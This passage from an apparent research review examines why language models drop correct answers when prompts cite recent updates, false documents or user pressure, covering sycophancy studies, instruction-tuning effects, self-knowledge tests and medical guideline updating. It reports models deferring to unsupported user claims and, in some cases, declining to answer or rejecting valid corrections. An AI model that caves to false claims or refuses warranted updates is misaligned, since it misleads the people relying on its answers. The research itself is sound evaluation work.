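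Newer models seem able to tell whether a newer document replaces an older one or is merely more recent. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with pairs of internet technical standards in which the later document either replaces the earlier one or only amends it. Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. They recognized 31 to 46 of 48 replacements, and wrongly treated the older standard as replaced in 6 to 9 of 48 cases where it was still in force. If they had always trusted the newer document, they would have made that mistake in all 48.

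All of those mistakes involved two documents with nearly identical titles, so this similarity may have misled the judges more than the dates did. Some of the mistakes are also debatable, because the later document introduced a new version of the same protocol. Shah and colleagues asked which standard applied on a given date, which draws attention to the difference between a standard being new and being valid. A reranker that sorts passages by relevance isn't prompted to consider that difference.

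Commercial search systems may already give newness more weight for some queries than for others. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that for highly time-sensitive queries, the frequency of cited pages halved with every 39 days of age, and that the ages of cited pages differed with the time-sensitivity of the query. This pattern could appear because the systems use newness as a sensible tie-breaker, or because the web has more new pages about current events. The study didn't change any dates, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

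## Why can a recency cue move a model off a correct answer?

There are at least four plausible explanations for why a recency cue makes a model give up a correct answer, and more than one can be true at once. They differ in which correct answers should be most at risk:

| Explanation | Correct answers most at risk |
|---|---|
| The model has stored answers from different times, and the cue favors the wrong one | Facts whose answer changed within the training text |
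| The model can't tell what it knows from what it missed | Facts that could have changed since training |
| Training to follow instructions taught the model to go along with supplied text | Any fact, even a stable one, if the prompt supplies a different answer |
| The model only slightly preferred the correct answer | Hard questions and obscure facts, whatever the cue |

Stored answers are the only explanation that researchers have tested causally by changing a model's internal state and observing which answer it then prefers, and that test concerns moves towards the right answer. For instruction training, researchers have compared models before and after it. The evidence on the other two explanations is consistent with them but doesn't establish a cause.

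### Two stored answers

Training text covers many years, so it may name one person as the head of a company in some places and a successor in others. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model has stored both names but prefers the older one. They took 8,746 changes of office-holder from the public database Wikidata, including heads of state, chief executives and sports coaches. They tested four open models that hadn't yet been trained as assistants. They asked each question once without a date and once with a phrase like "As of 2024", using a date when the newer person held the office.

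The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two names. Without a date, the models preferred the older name in 53.0% to 54.4% of cases. Adding the date raised the newer name's log probability by an average of 0.09 to 0.18 nats per token (a word or part of a word), depending on the model. A gain of 0.18 nats multiplies a token's probability by e^0.18, or about 1.20. The gains add up over a name, so a three-token name would gain 0.54 nats and become about 1.7 times as likely.

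This average doesn't give the odds between the two names, because the date can change the older name's probability too. In most cases, the older name kept its lead. The researchers counted a conflict when the older name was more probable without the date and the newer name was more probable with it. They also required a minimum probability for the newer name, to exclude changes that the model hadn't learned. Conflicts made up 4.1% of the remaining cases for the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and 10.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama, the older name was more probable in roughly 4,700 cases overall, and only 596 of them were conflicts.

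The researchers then tried several ways of moving the models to the newer name in these conflicts:

| Conflicts moved to the newer name (%) | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date before the question, such as "In 2024:" | 61.4 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Instruction to give the most up-to-date fact | 41.6 | 27.8 | 15.4 | 19.3 |
| Internal change in the direction of the date's effect | 51.5 | 61.7 | 29.3 | 38.2 |
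| Random internal change of the same size | 25.7 | 17.7 | 24.1 | 31.2 |

The "As of" date had already worked on every conflict in the table, so the first row shows only that a second way of giving the date usually works on the same cases. It does not show that a date corrects 61% to 81% of outdated answers, and its support for the idea that a date brings out stored knowledge is weaker than it looks. Selecting cases this way also favors dates over the general instruction in the second row.

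The last two rows are part of the causal test. The researchers measured the average change the date made to a model's internal state, then added that change while the model processed the question without a date. For the two Qwen models, this worked much better than a random change of the same size. For Mistral and Llama, it was only 5 to 7 points better, so a large part of the effect could have come from disturbing the model in any direction.

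In another test, the researchers copied the internal state at the last token of the prompt from the dated question into the undated one, in a single layer (one of the 28 or 32 successive processing steps in these models). At the most effective layer, copying moved 72% to 85% of conflicts to the newer name. This is partly expected, because late in processing, the state at the last token largely determines the next token. The average change also worked in an early layer where copying had almost no effect. Together, the two tests show that changing the internal state can change the preference, but not that the preference is stored in one place.

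These results depend on comparing two given names. When the models wrote answers freely, none of the methods consistently produced the newer name. Hossain and colleagues tested only facts that had changed, so they couldn't measure whether a date leads models to change correct answers about stable facts. Adding a date changed 2% to 7% of answers in comparison cases without a conflict, but this measure doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse.

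Stored answers explain corrections like those in *ViAdminShift* well, where a date brought out the new name of a Vietnamese province. They could also explain losses when a cue favors an outdated or irrelevant stored answer. But they don't explain why a model would accept that NATO has 33 members, because it is unlikely to have stored 33 as a newer answer. The competing answer has to come from the prompt for false claims like this.

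### What a model can't rule out

A model may give up a correct answer because it can't tell whether it would know about a change. If a prompt claims that a new country has joined NATO, such a model has little basis for rejecting the claim, even if the country supposedly joined well within the model's training period. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge their own knowledge, using 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026 about monthly economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions.

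In one version, the model had only to choose the correct answer. In another, each possible answer appeared twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with a statement that the model didn't know and was guessing. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would get about 27% of these facts right.

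GPT-5 answered 76% of them correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. The full set includes facts from after its training, so some of that caution was justified. To separate the two periods, the researchers estimated from each model's accuracy when its knowledge ended:

| Facts the model claimed not to know (%) | Before its knowledge ended | Correct answers among these | After its knowledge ended | Correct answers among these |
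|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 75 | 100 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57 | 53 | 96 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 37 | 97 | 32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 31 | 78 | 27 |

For almost all of the later facts, three of the four models recognized that they didn't know the answer, so models can sometimes tell what lies beyond their training. But GPT-5 also denied knowing almost half the facts from before its training cutoff, and it answered three quarters of those correctly. A denial from GPT-5 therefore doesn't reliably show that it lacks the fact.

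Llama made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed knowledge of the next seven quarters. If uncertainty makes models accept updates, GPT-5 should give up answers from within its training period too easily, and Llama should too often reject real changes from those seven quarters. Qian and colleagues didn't give the models any updates, so their results can't confirm either prediction.

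The type of fact should also affect how often a recency cue moves a model off a correct answer. GPT-5 chose the correct share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. For interest-rate decisions, the share that each of the four models claimed to know was much closer to its accuracy. A test of false updates could check whether models abandon correct answers more often for share prices than for rate decisions.

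A date cue can make a model deny knowing an answer without making it much less likely to give that answer. When the study told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the day before the month in question, the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 but "predicted" the exact figure of $55.51.

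*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* found a similar mismatch in how models treat today's date. The researchers asked models for the current year and also inferred it from their verb tenses. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". They defined a model's implied current year as the year at which present and future verbs became more likely than past ones. Across 13 raw models, this implied year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

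They then put a line such as "The current year is 2058" in the system prompt and repeated both measurements. They tried 351 different years from 1900 to 2250:

| Target year matched exactly (%) | Year given when asked | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, trained with a year in the system prompt | 94.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 53.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |

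When asked what year it was, the small OLMo model almost always gave the year in the prompt, but the year implied by its verb tenses always stayed between 2019 and 2030. A model can evidently repeat a date correctly without using it consistently. This may help explain why putting today's date in the system prompt corrected few answers about Vietnam's provinces, though choosing a verb tense is very different from answering questions about provincial boundaries.

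The researchers also changed the internal representation of the year in a larger OLMo model, and its verb tense changed too. This experiment causally tested how the model connects years with verbs, but not whether confusion about the current year makes models give up correct answers.

### Training to go along with the prompt

Assistant training teaches a raw model to follow instructions and use the material it receives, which could also make it more likely to accept false material. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, compared four open models before and after this training. They used 1,464 questions from three collections and gave the models a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. They measured the switch rate but used a different name for it.

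| Switch rate with a false paragraph from the user (%, raw model → assistant) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.8 → 85.5 | 52.3 → 77.3 | 37.2 → 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 → 91.1 | 52.7 → 92.4 | 30.7 → 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3 → 86.1 | 68.6 → 84.6 | 28.6 → 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.3 → 89.9 | 54.6 → 84.3 | 33.7 → 57.0 |

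The rate rose in all 12 comparisons, by 10.6 to 39.7 points. These comparisons are better evidence for a cause than comparisons of unrelated models, because each assistant was developed from the raw model it is compared with. But each version has its own set of initially correct answers, so the two rates can be based on different questions. Raw models also have no standard format for conversations, so the researchers had to improvise one.

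Yao and colleagues found nearly the opposite with one-line suggestions, which changed assistants' answers less often than raw models' because the assistants had larger leads. Both results can be right if assistant training makes models more confident in their answers and also teaches them to rely on a document when instructed to. Han and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct the models to choose an answer "based on the document", so an assistant that followed a false document was also following its instructions.

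The researchers tried another system prompt that told the models to use their own knowledge if the document appeared to be wrong. On Natural Questions, this lowered GPT-4o's switch rate by 69.1% and GPT-4o mini's by 20.1%. (The paper calls these percentage points, but GPT-4o's rates were all below 56% before the change, so they must be relative changes.) GPT-4o had apparently followed many of the false documents because of the original instruction, not because it couldn't recognize the errors. The new prompt barely changed the open models' rates, so they may have missed the errors or not followed the new instruction.

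Assistant training also changed whose text influenced the models more. The researchers put the false paragraph in either a user message or a message supposedly written by the assistant. All four raw models followed it more often when it was in the assistant's message, but after training, three of them followed it more often when it was in the user's. If the same holds for claims labelled as recent, a user who types "a recent update says X" would have more influence on these assistants than on the raw models they came from.

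None of the false paragraphs claimed to be new. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger combination of recency and instruction. To train new facts into models, the researchers needed examples of reasoning that used those facts. In one version of the method, they gave Qwen3-32B a single fact, called it "the most recent real-world knowledge", and told the model that the fact superseded its existing knowledge. They then trained a copy of the model to reproduce the resulting reasoning, usually without showing it the fact.

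Many of the facts were false and could not plausibly have been news. One was that Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968, is a citizen of Vietnam, and one of the questions written for it was about the capital of his country of citizenship. Another was that the film director Zhang Yimou is a citizen of Ghana. Given that fact and the instructions, the model reasoned that the port city it needed to name must be in Ghana and answered Tema, without objecting that Zhang is Chinese.

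We can't conclude from this reasoning that the words "most recent" made the model disregard what it knew, because the prompt also told it to. The researchers wanted it to comply and used the resulting text to train the copy. Testing the effect of the recency label would require one prompt that gives the same instruction without mentioning recency, and another that uses the same label without the instruction.

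Gao and colleagues found that the model sometimes used a supplied fact without treating it as true. Its reasoning was to use the fact "even if it's conflicting with real-world knowledge". They saw this skepticism when they gave the model isolated facts, and trained copies of the model learned more from invented news stories than from such facts. The stories had dates and explained how the change happened, but they were also longer and came with their own instruction to override prior knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show how much the dates contributed.

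### Answers that were never secure

A weak cue can change a model's answer if the model only slightly preferred the correct one. Yao and colleagues make this precise by distinguishing between a cue's push and an answer's lead. The higher switch rates on hard exam questions fit this explanation, as do the small shifts that Hossain and colleagues measured. Multiplying the newer name's probability per token by 1.1 or 1.2 can reverse a slight preference but will rarely reverse a strong one.

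Han and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. Without the false paragraph, the four open assistants answered 68% to 81% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly and 60% to 71% of those in the other two collections. Their switch rates were lowest on TruthfulQA. However, stronger knowledge isn't the only possible reason, because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions and models may have learned to recognize the arguments for them.

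Lucky guesses are also more common on yes-or-no questions, which may raise the switch rates on BoolQ, but they can't account for most of the switches in stronger models. GPT-4o answered 93.3% of the BoolQ questions correctly without the false paragraph, so few of its correct answers could have been guesses. It still switched away from 74.5% of those correct answers when a user supplied the paragraph. Some of them may have been only slightly more probable than the alternative, but the instruction to use the document explains the switches at least as well.

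Weak answers explain why the same cue changes some answers and not others, but not why it pushes a model in a particular direction. They can therefore add to the effect of any of the other causes. They also aren't specific to recency, since a claim of expertise or an irrelevant sentence could overturn the same answers.

The link between hard questions and switching is only a correlation, because hard questions can differ from easy ones in many ways. To test for causation, researchers could train a model to answer a random half of the questions more confidently, then apply the same cue to both halves. If the model switched fewer answers in the trained half, the strength of the original answer would be at least part of the cause.

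A model's self-reported knowledge could help researchers find its weak answers, but this would work better for some models than others. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right on 83% of the facts it reported as known and 34% of those it reported as unknown. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 65% and 48%.

### Does the written reasoning reveal the influence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions a recency cue. In one example from Gao and colleagues, an invented news article reported that Lakshmi Mittal had replaced Sundar Pichai as head of Google. The model wrote that Pichai had the job according to its training data, but that the user wanted it to use the article, and it gave Mittal as its answer. The model could therefore still produce the old answer, and its reasoning included an explicit reason for not using it.

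This still doesn't show which part of the prompt changed the answer. The article had a recent date, described the change in detail, and came with a statement that it superseded earlier information. Any one of these alone might have led the model to answer "Mittal".

Whether a model mentions a cue doesn't prove whether the cue had an effect. Some of Marioriyad and colleagues' judges, for instance, never mentioned the dates that had changed their choices. GPT-5's denials of knowledge are a related case. A past date greatly changed what it claimed to know, but its answers stayed almost the same.

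Written reasoning can also affect the answer. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on false facts, using examples that contained only final answers. On questions that combined a false fact with real knowledge, the model gave the expected answer 89.0% of the time when it answered directly, but only 43.6% when it reasoned first. In one case, it recalled the false fact, called it fictional and went back to what it had originally learned. With realistic updates about invented people, reasoning first made almost no difference (93.8% and 94.4%).

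The researchers had trained these facts into the model, so the result may not apply to claims in a prompt. But it suggests that reasoning can expose conflicts between a new claim and the model's existing knowledge, and that this helps most when the claim is implausible. Reasoning may be less effective against a plausible false update, such as a new NATO member.

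## When should a model change its answer because something is said to be new?

A model should give up its answer when the claimed new one has become more likely to be right. That depends on how plausible the change was before anyone claimed it, and on how much more often such a claim turns up when it is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds that the claimed answer is right = p·r / ((1 − p)·f)

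Here p is the chance, before the model sees the claim, that the claimed answer is now correct. The chance that the model sees the claim is r if the claim is true and f if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r = 0.5 and f = 0.01, so the model is 50 times as likely to see the claim if it is true as if it is false.

| The claim contradicts | p | Odds | Chance that the claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
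| A stable fact, such as the year the Berlin Wall fell | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| A changing fact, such as the head of a company | 0.3 | 21.4 | 96% |

A model should reject the sentence "A recent update says the answer is X" in the first case and accept it in the second. With these values of r and f, the claim is more likely right than wrong once p passes about 2%, so a model can reasonably accept a report of a change that it considered unlikely before reading the report.

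The prior chance p is the chance that the specific claimed answer is true, rather than the chance that the answer has changed at all. If there is a 30% chance that a company has replaced its chief executive since a model was trained, and 1,000 people are equally likely to be the successor, each has only a 0.03% chance. A report that names one of them can still be convincing, because a false report would also be unlikely to name that person. If false reports are spread evenly over the same 1,000 people, f drops to 0.00001 and the odds are about 15 to 1. But someone who invents a successor will probably choose a plausible one, which raises f for the names that a model would accept most easily.

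The word "recent" can explain why a claim about a changing fact conflicts with the training data. But anyone can add the word to a false claim, so it makes a claim more credible only if true claims include it more often than false ones do. For a stable fact, the word should, if anything, make the claim less credible, because a source that reports a change in something like the number of sides of a hexagon is unreliable.

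Repeating a claim should have little effect on the model's answer. A user who insists four times that NATO has 33 members would probably insist just as much if mistaken, so r and f are nearly equal for the repetitions.

The claim adds ln(r/f), which is 3.9 in the example, to the log odds of the claimed answer. This corresponds closely to the "push" that Yao and colleagues measured, and the formula shows roughly how large a push the evidence can justify.

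### How often answers change

Estimating p requires knowing how quickly the answer to a question goes out of date. FreshQA, the question set from *FreshLLMs*, has 600 questions, divided equally among those whose answers never change, those whose answers change slowly, those whose answers change fast, and those with a false premise. The researchers chose the equal split, so it doesn't show how often answers change for the questions people usually ask. They also left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week.

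Even the never-changing group of questions includes one whose answer changed. It asks whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States. The novel did so in 2023 and will presumably stay there, but a model trained in 2022 would have learned that it hadn't. That model would be right to change its answer, even though the correct answer is now fixed.

Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, use a finer scale of 12 classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. They also record whether the rate of change depends on circumstances, and classify 1,121 of their 4,031 questions (28%) this way. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but not between them.

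That share is hard to interpret. Many of the questions come from collections about time-sensitive facts. The labels come from a language model, Llama 3.3, which classified each question 13 times. If its answers differed, the researchers treated the question as one whose rate depends on circumstances, although the model may just have been unsure. Human annotators agreed with the recency class for 76% of 240 sampled questions.

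The average rate at which an answer changes gives a rough probability that it has changed since training. If an answer changes every four years on average, and a change is equally likely at any time, the chance of at least one change in the year after training is 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22%. For scheduled changes such as elections, the estimate should use the scheduled dates instead.

Six open models often misjudged the rates when given only the question. The best, Gemma 3 27B, chose the exact class 52% of the time when also given a few examples, and the exact or a neighbouring class 79% of the time. A neighbouring class may be close enough, because confusing "a few months" with "a year" distorts p much less than confusing "a year" with "never".

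Gemma had more trouble adjusting to circumstances. Piryani and colleagues gave it the same question with two descriptions of the situation that called for different classes. It was right 47% of the time with one description and 45% with the other, but right with both for only 15% of questions. If the two results were independent, it would have been right with both for about 21%. The model apparently tended to keep its first estimate when the situation changed.

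Piryani and colleagues conclude that a description also often misled models about questions whose answers change at the same rate whatever the circumstances, but accuracy on these questions fell in only 5 of 18 combinations of model and prompting method.

### Judging the change by the evidence available

Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct, because the model has no list of correct answers to check against. A model sometimes follows good evidence to a wrong answer, or accepts a groundless claim that happens to be true. The formula also has no term for what is true.

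They also argue that sycophancy about facts is a fault in an otherwise useful process. Models revise their answers in response to information in the prompt, and sycophancy occurs when they give a user's claim more weight than it deserves. They tested this on two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took hard exam questions that the models had answered correctly and added one sentence that supported a wrong option.

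Every kind of source led some models to abandon the right answer. Experts, textbooks and several agreeing sources did this much more often than the user's own belief. Models also adopted a source's answer more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and another source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with whichever seemed more trustworthy.

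The formula shows how large the effect of stated accuracy should be. Take a question with four options, a source whose errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, and a model that considers the three options it rejected equally likely:

| Source's stated accuracy | r/f | Chance that the claim is right if the model was 80% sure of another answer | The same if it was 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 5% | 1% |
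| 50% | 3 | 18% | 5% |
| 90% | 27 | 66% | 31% |

Only the 90% source justifies a switch, and only for the less confident model. In Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma came close to this pattern. Whether Qwen3-32B switched did not depend on the source's stated accuracy, which is hard to justify on any assumptions.

Shapira and colleagues also had the models call a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer. The tool was among the most influential sources, but most models were almost as likely to follow a user who merely reported its result. A user can misread or invent a result, so the report should have counted for less. The models seem to have responded to the mention of a lookup, giving little weight to whether the result came directly from the tool or through a user.

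### Unsupported claims about stable facts

Most exam answers don't change, so "I believe the answer is B" gives a model that knows the answer very little reason to switch. In a comparison by Shapira and colleagues on a mixed set of questions, Sonnet 5 still adopted the user's answer 78% of the time, compared with 21% for Opus 5. On half of those questions, the model had started out wrong and the user was right. If both halves count equally, Sonnet 5 must have followed the user to a wrong answer on at least 56% of the other half, even if it accepted every correction.

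The researchers measured the size of the shift in two small open models, using school science and common-sense questions. A source that asserted a wrong answer raised that answer's log odds by these amounts:

| Rise in log odds of the wrong answer | User's belief | Source described as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 6.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.37 | 24.97 |

If the models were following the formula, these numbers would equal ln(r/f). A source that is right 90% of the time on four-option questions justifies a rise of 3.3. Llama's rise of 5.59 would require a source that is right about 99% of the time, but the prompt gave only the user's bare opinion. Describing the source as reliable added less than one point for Llama. The probabilities that a model assigns to its answers can be badly calibrated, and Qwen's very large values probably reflect this more than the weight it gave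 the user's opinion. But the Llama figures are hard to reconcile with giving that opinion the right weight.

Such claims are the hardest test of the idea that models weigh evidence, but some results support that idea. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect whether the answer was supposedly for the user or only for a private grader, so pleasing the user doesn't seem to be the main cause. Zeroing 1,000 of the weights that supported sycophancy in the small models also made them less responsive to reliable sources, including correct ones. The two behaviors therefore depend on some of the same weights, and training against sycophancy could make a model too resistant to correction.

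Other results fit less well. The four larger models followed a claim more often when it came from the user than from a friend or a stranger, although none of them gave any reason to believe it. Yao and colleagues' results also suggest that some of what looks like updating is a response to an answer simply being mentioned.

Shapira and colleagues didn't label any of the claims in their prompts as new, so their results don't show whether a recency label would make models switch answers more often.

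### When the guideline changes and the answer doesn't

Medical guidelines combine both kinds of fact, because a new edition replaces some recommendations and repeats the rest. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, had experts compare older test questions with the latest guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centers:

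| Guideline | New versions per year | Older answers that still agree with the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer (hepatocellular carcinoma) | 1–3 | 92.2% |
| Non-small-cell lung cancer | 4–6 | 43.8% |

The liver cancer guideline is updated at least once a year, but most of the older answers stay the same. If a prompt announces an update without giving its content, a model should keep its answer about liver cancer and perhaps mention that a newer version exists. For lung cancer, the same announcement is a good reason to look up the current text. A model that treats every announcement alike will change its answers too readily for liver cancer or not readily enough for lung cancer.

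An "updated guideline" that also names an answer is stronger evidence if it is real. The invented guidelines in MedMisBench show how easily a fake one can be put in a prompt, and f is high in settings where such fakes are common.

Outdated answer keys can make a justified change look like an error. Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on recommendations from current guidelines. With their most successful training format, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on a new set of lung-cancer cases scored by current standards, but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on older lung-cancer questions. On older liver-cancer questions, where most answers still hold, it rose from 63.1% to 82.1%. The model probably lost points on the older lung-cancer questions for following the new recommendations, although the two lung-cancer tests also differ in their questions.

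### Under-updating with the new text supplied

Caution has a cost when the update is real. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revised recommendations from successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline, and another model, GPT-5, graded the advice that they wrote. These are five of the 14:

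| Responses (%) | Recognized the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol left out or altered some part of the revision in about a fifth of its answers. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, most of them sampled from the main results, and judged that 144 didn't fully incorporate the revision. They considered 61 of those clinically incorrect.

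Most of the incomplete answers probably did not come from models holding on to old advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its responses. Other errors included omitting a condition for treatment or misstating how strongly the guideline recommends it. Models were also much less likely to include longer new recommendations in full, as one would expect if they mainly dropped details.

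Old content remained in answers most often when the revision changed an existing recommendation rather than adding a new one. Qwen kept some old content in 10.7% of answers when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, 10.6% when a recommendation had been extended to more patients, and 3.0% when the recommendation was new. A modified recommendation resembles the old one, so the change may be easy to miss.

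Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen to prioritize the updated evidence. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation stayed almost the same, at 59.3%. The instruction evidently helps a model drop old advice but doesn't make it use the new advice more fully. Every case involved a real revision, so the test can't show whether the instruction would also make the model abandon advice that was still valid.

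### Under-updating from stored knowledge

When a prompt supplies no new text, a model has to rely on whichever version of a fact it learned. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about medical recommendations that had changed, with both the current and the outdated recommendation among the options. GPT-5 chose the current one 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, chose the outdated one 27.1% of the time.

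The models' accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the knowledge cutoff. This may be because older guidelines have had more time to be cited and discussed in the training text. A model should therefore take an update seriously even if the change came a year or two before its cutoff, because its training text may contain far more about the previous version.

The models were also poor at identifying when each version applied. Guan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether it agreed with the old and the new recommendation for each year from 2000 to 2026. Its answers changed at the right time in only 3.6% of cases and followed no coherent pattern in 78.2%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 55 cases, and the test is strict because all 54 answers for a case must fall in a consistent order. Still, a model that can't reliably identify when a recommendation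 changed has a poor basis for judging whether a claimed change is new.

Searching for the current guideline didn't reliably improve accuracy. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current recommendations from 79.7% to 85.3%, but another lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved web pages that may have contradicted it.

### True news from after the cutoff

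A surprising event has a low prior chance even if it happened. Suppose p is 0.001 and a user mentions the event without a source. If r/f is 50, as before, the chance that the report is true is about 5%, so a model would be right to doubt it. If the prompt instead contains reports from reputable outlets that are 5,000 times as likely to appear if the event happened as if it didn't, the chance is 83%, and a model that still rejected the news would be under-updating.

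Even at 5%, flatly denying the event would be a mistake. The model can say that it has no record of the event, which may have happened after its training. A model that overestimates how far its knowledge extends, as Llama-3.3-70B did in Qian and colleagues' tests, is probably more likely to deny such news.

The results for Opus 5 are indirect evidence that a model can reject true claims too often. In the mixed set of questions, it adopted only 27% of the answers from sources described as trustworthy, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Half of the answers from these sources corrected the model's own mistakes, so Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the corrections, even if it adopted no false answers. But these were exam questions, and rejecting a source may have been reasonable when the prompt merely described it as an expert or a textbook.

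The false-premise questions in FreshQA test for the opposite error, accepting an event that never happened. One asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play. In April 2023, GPT-4 corrected 66.9% of the false premises overall but 83.9% of those about the period before 2022, so it was evidently worse at spotting invented events from 2022 onwards. Its training data mostly ended before then, which left it little basis for telling a false premise about that period from true news.

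GPT-4 also avoided the choice on 60% of the fast-changing questions by declining to answer, compared with 16% for ChatGPT, and its accuracy on them never exceeded 15%. Newer models have long since replaced both, and the questions contained no news for them to accept or reject. A direct test would pair true reports from after a model's cutoff with equally plausible invented ones, attribute both to the same sources, and count how often the model accepts each.

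## What reduces wrong changes without blocking right ones?

A model that ignores all claims about recent changes will never accept an invented 33rd member of NATO. But if its training ended before March 2024, it will also reject a correct report that Sweden has joined. Tests of a remedy should therefore measure both the wrong changes it prevents and the right changes it blocks.

### Training a model to resist pressure

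Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both effects for several methods of reducing sycophancy. They used two rates:

unsupported yielding = N(right at first, wrong after pressure) ÷ N(right at first)

rational updating = N(wrong at first, right after evidence) ÷ N(wrong at first)

The pressure was a message such as "I think the answer is X. Are you sure?", where X was wrong. The evidence was a short reference note supporting the right answer. A good model has a low rate of yielding to the pressure and a high rate of updating on the evidence.

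The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), little-known people and things (PopQA), claims to verify (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems (AQuA). Before any treatment, average yielding ranged from 17.1% for Qwen3-8B to 73.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, and average updating ranged from 53.7% to 64.1%. When the same note began with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim, the share of their errors that the models corrected was 7 to 15 percentage points lower.

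The main method was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one reply over another. One version taught the models to keep right answers under pressure, another taught them to accept evidence, and a third combined the two. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Change in rate (points) | Resisting pressure: yielding | Resisting pressure: updating | Combined training: yielding | Combined training: updating |
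|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, training the model to resist pressure prevented many wrong changes but blocked even more right ones. On PopQA, the same training reduced wrong changes and increased right ones, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Training a model only to accept evidence could increase both kinds of change. On AQuA, it raised Llama's rate of right changes by 15.0 points and its rate of wrong changes by 11.7.

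Training to resist pressure lowered yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, it also lowered updating, with the note presented either neutrally or as the user's claim. It raised yielding on all four question sets for Qwen3-8B, the model that yielded least before training. Combined training still produced both gains and losses in 7 of the 16 combinations. Training on the preferred replies alone produced similar trade-offs.

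Some of these losses are tiny. When the note was presented as the user's claim, Llama's 3.0-point loss in updating on TruthfulQA amounted to about two answers, because the test set had only 120 questions. The large losses on EX-FEVER and AQuA are harder to dismiss.

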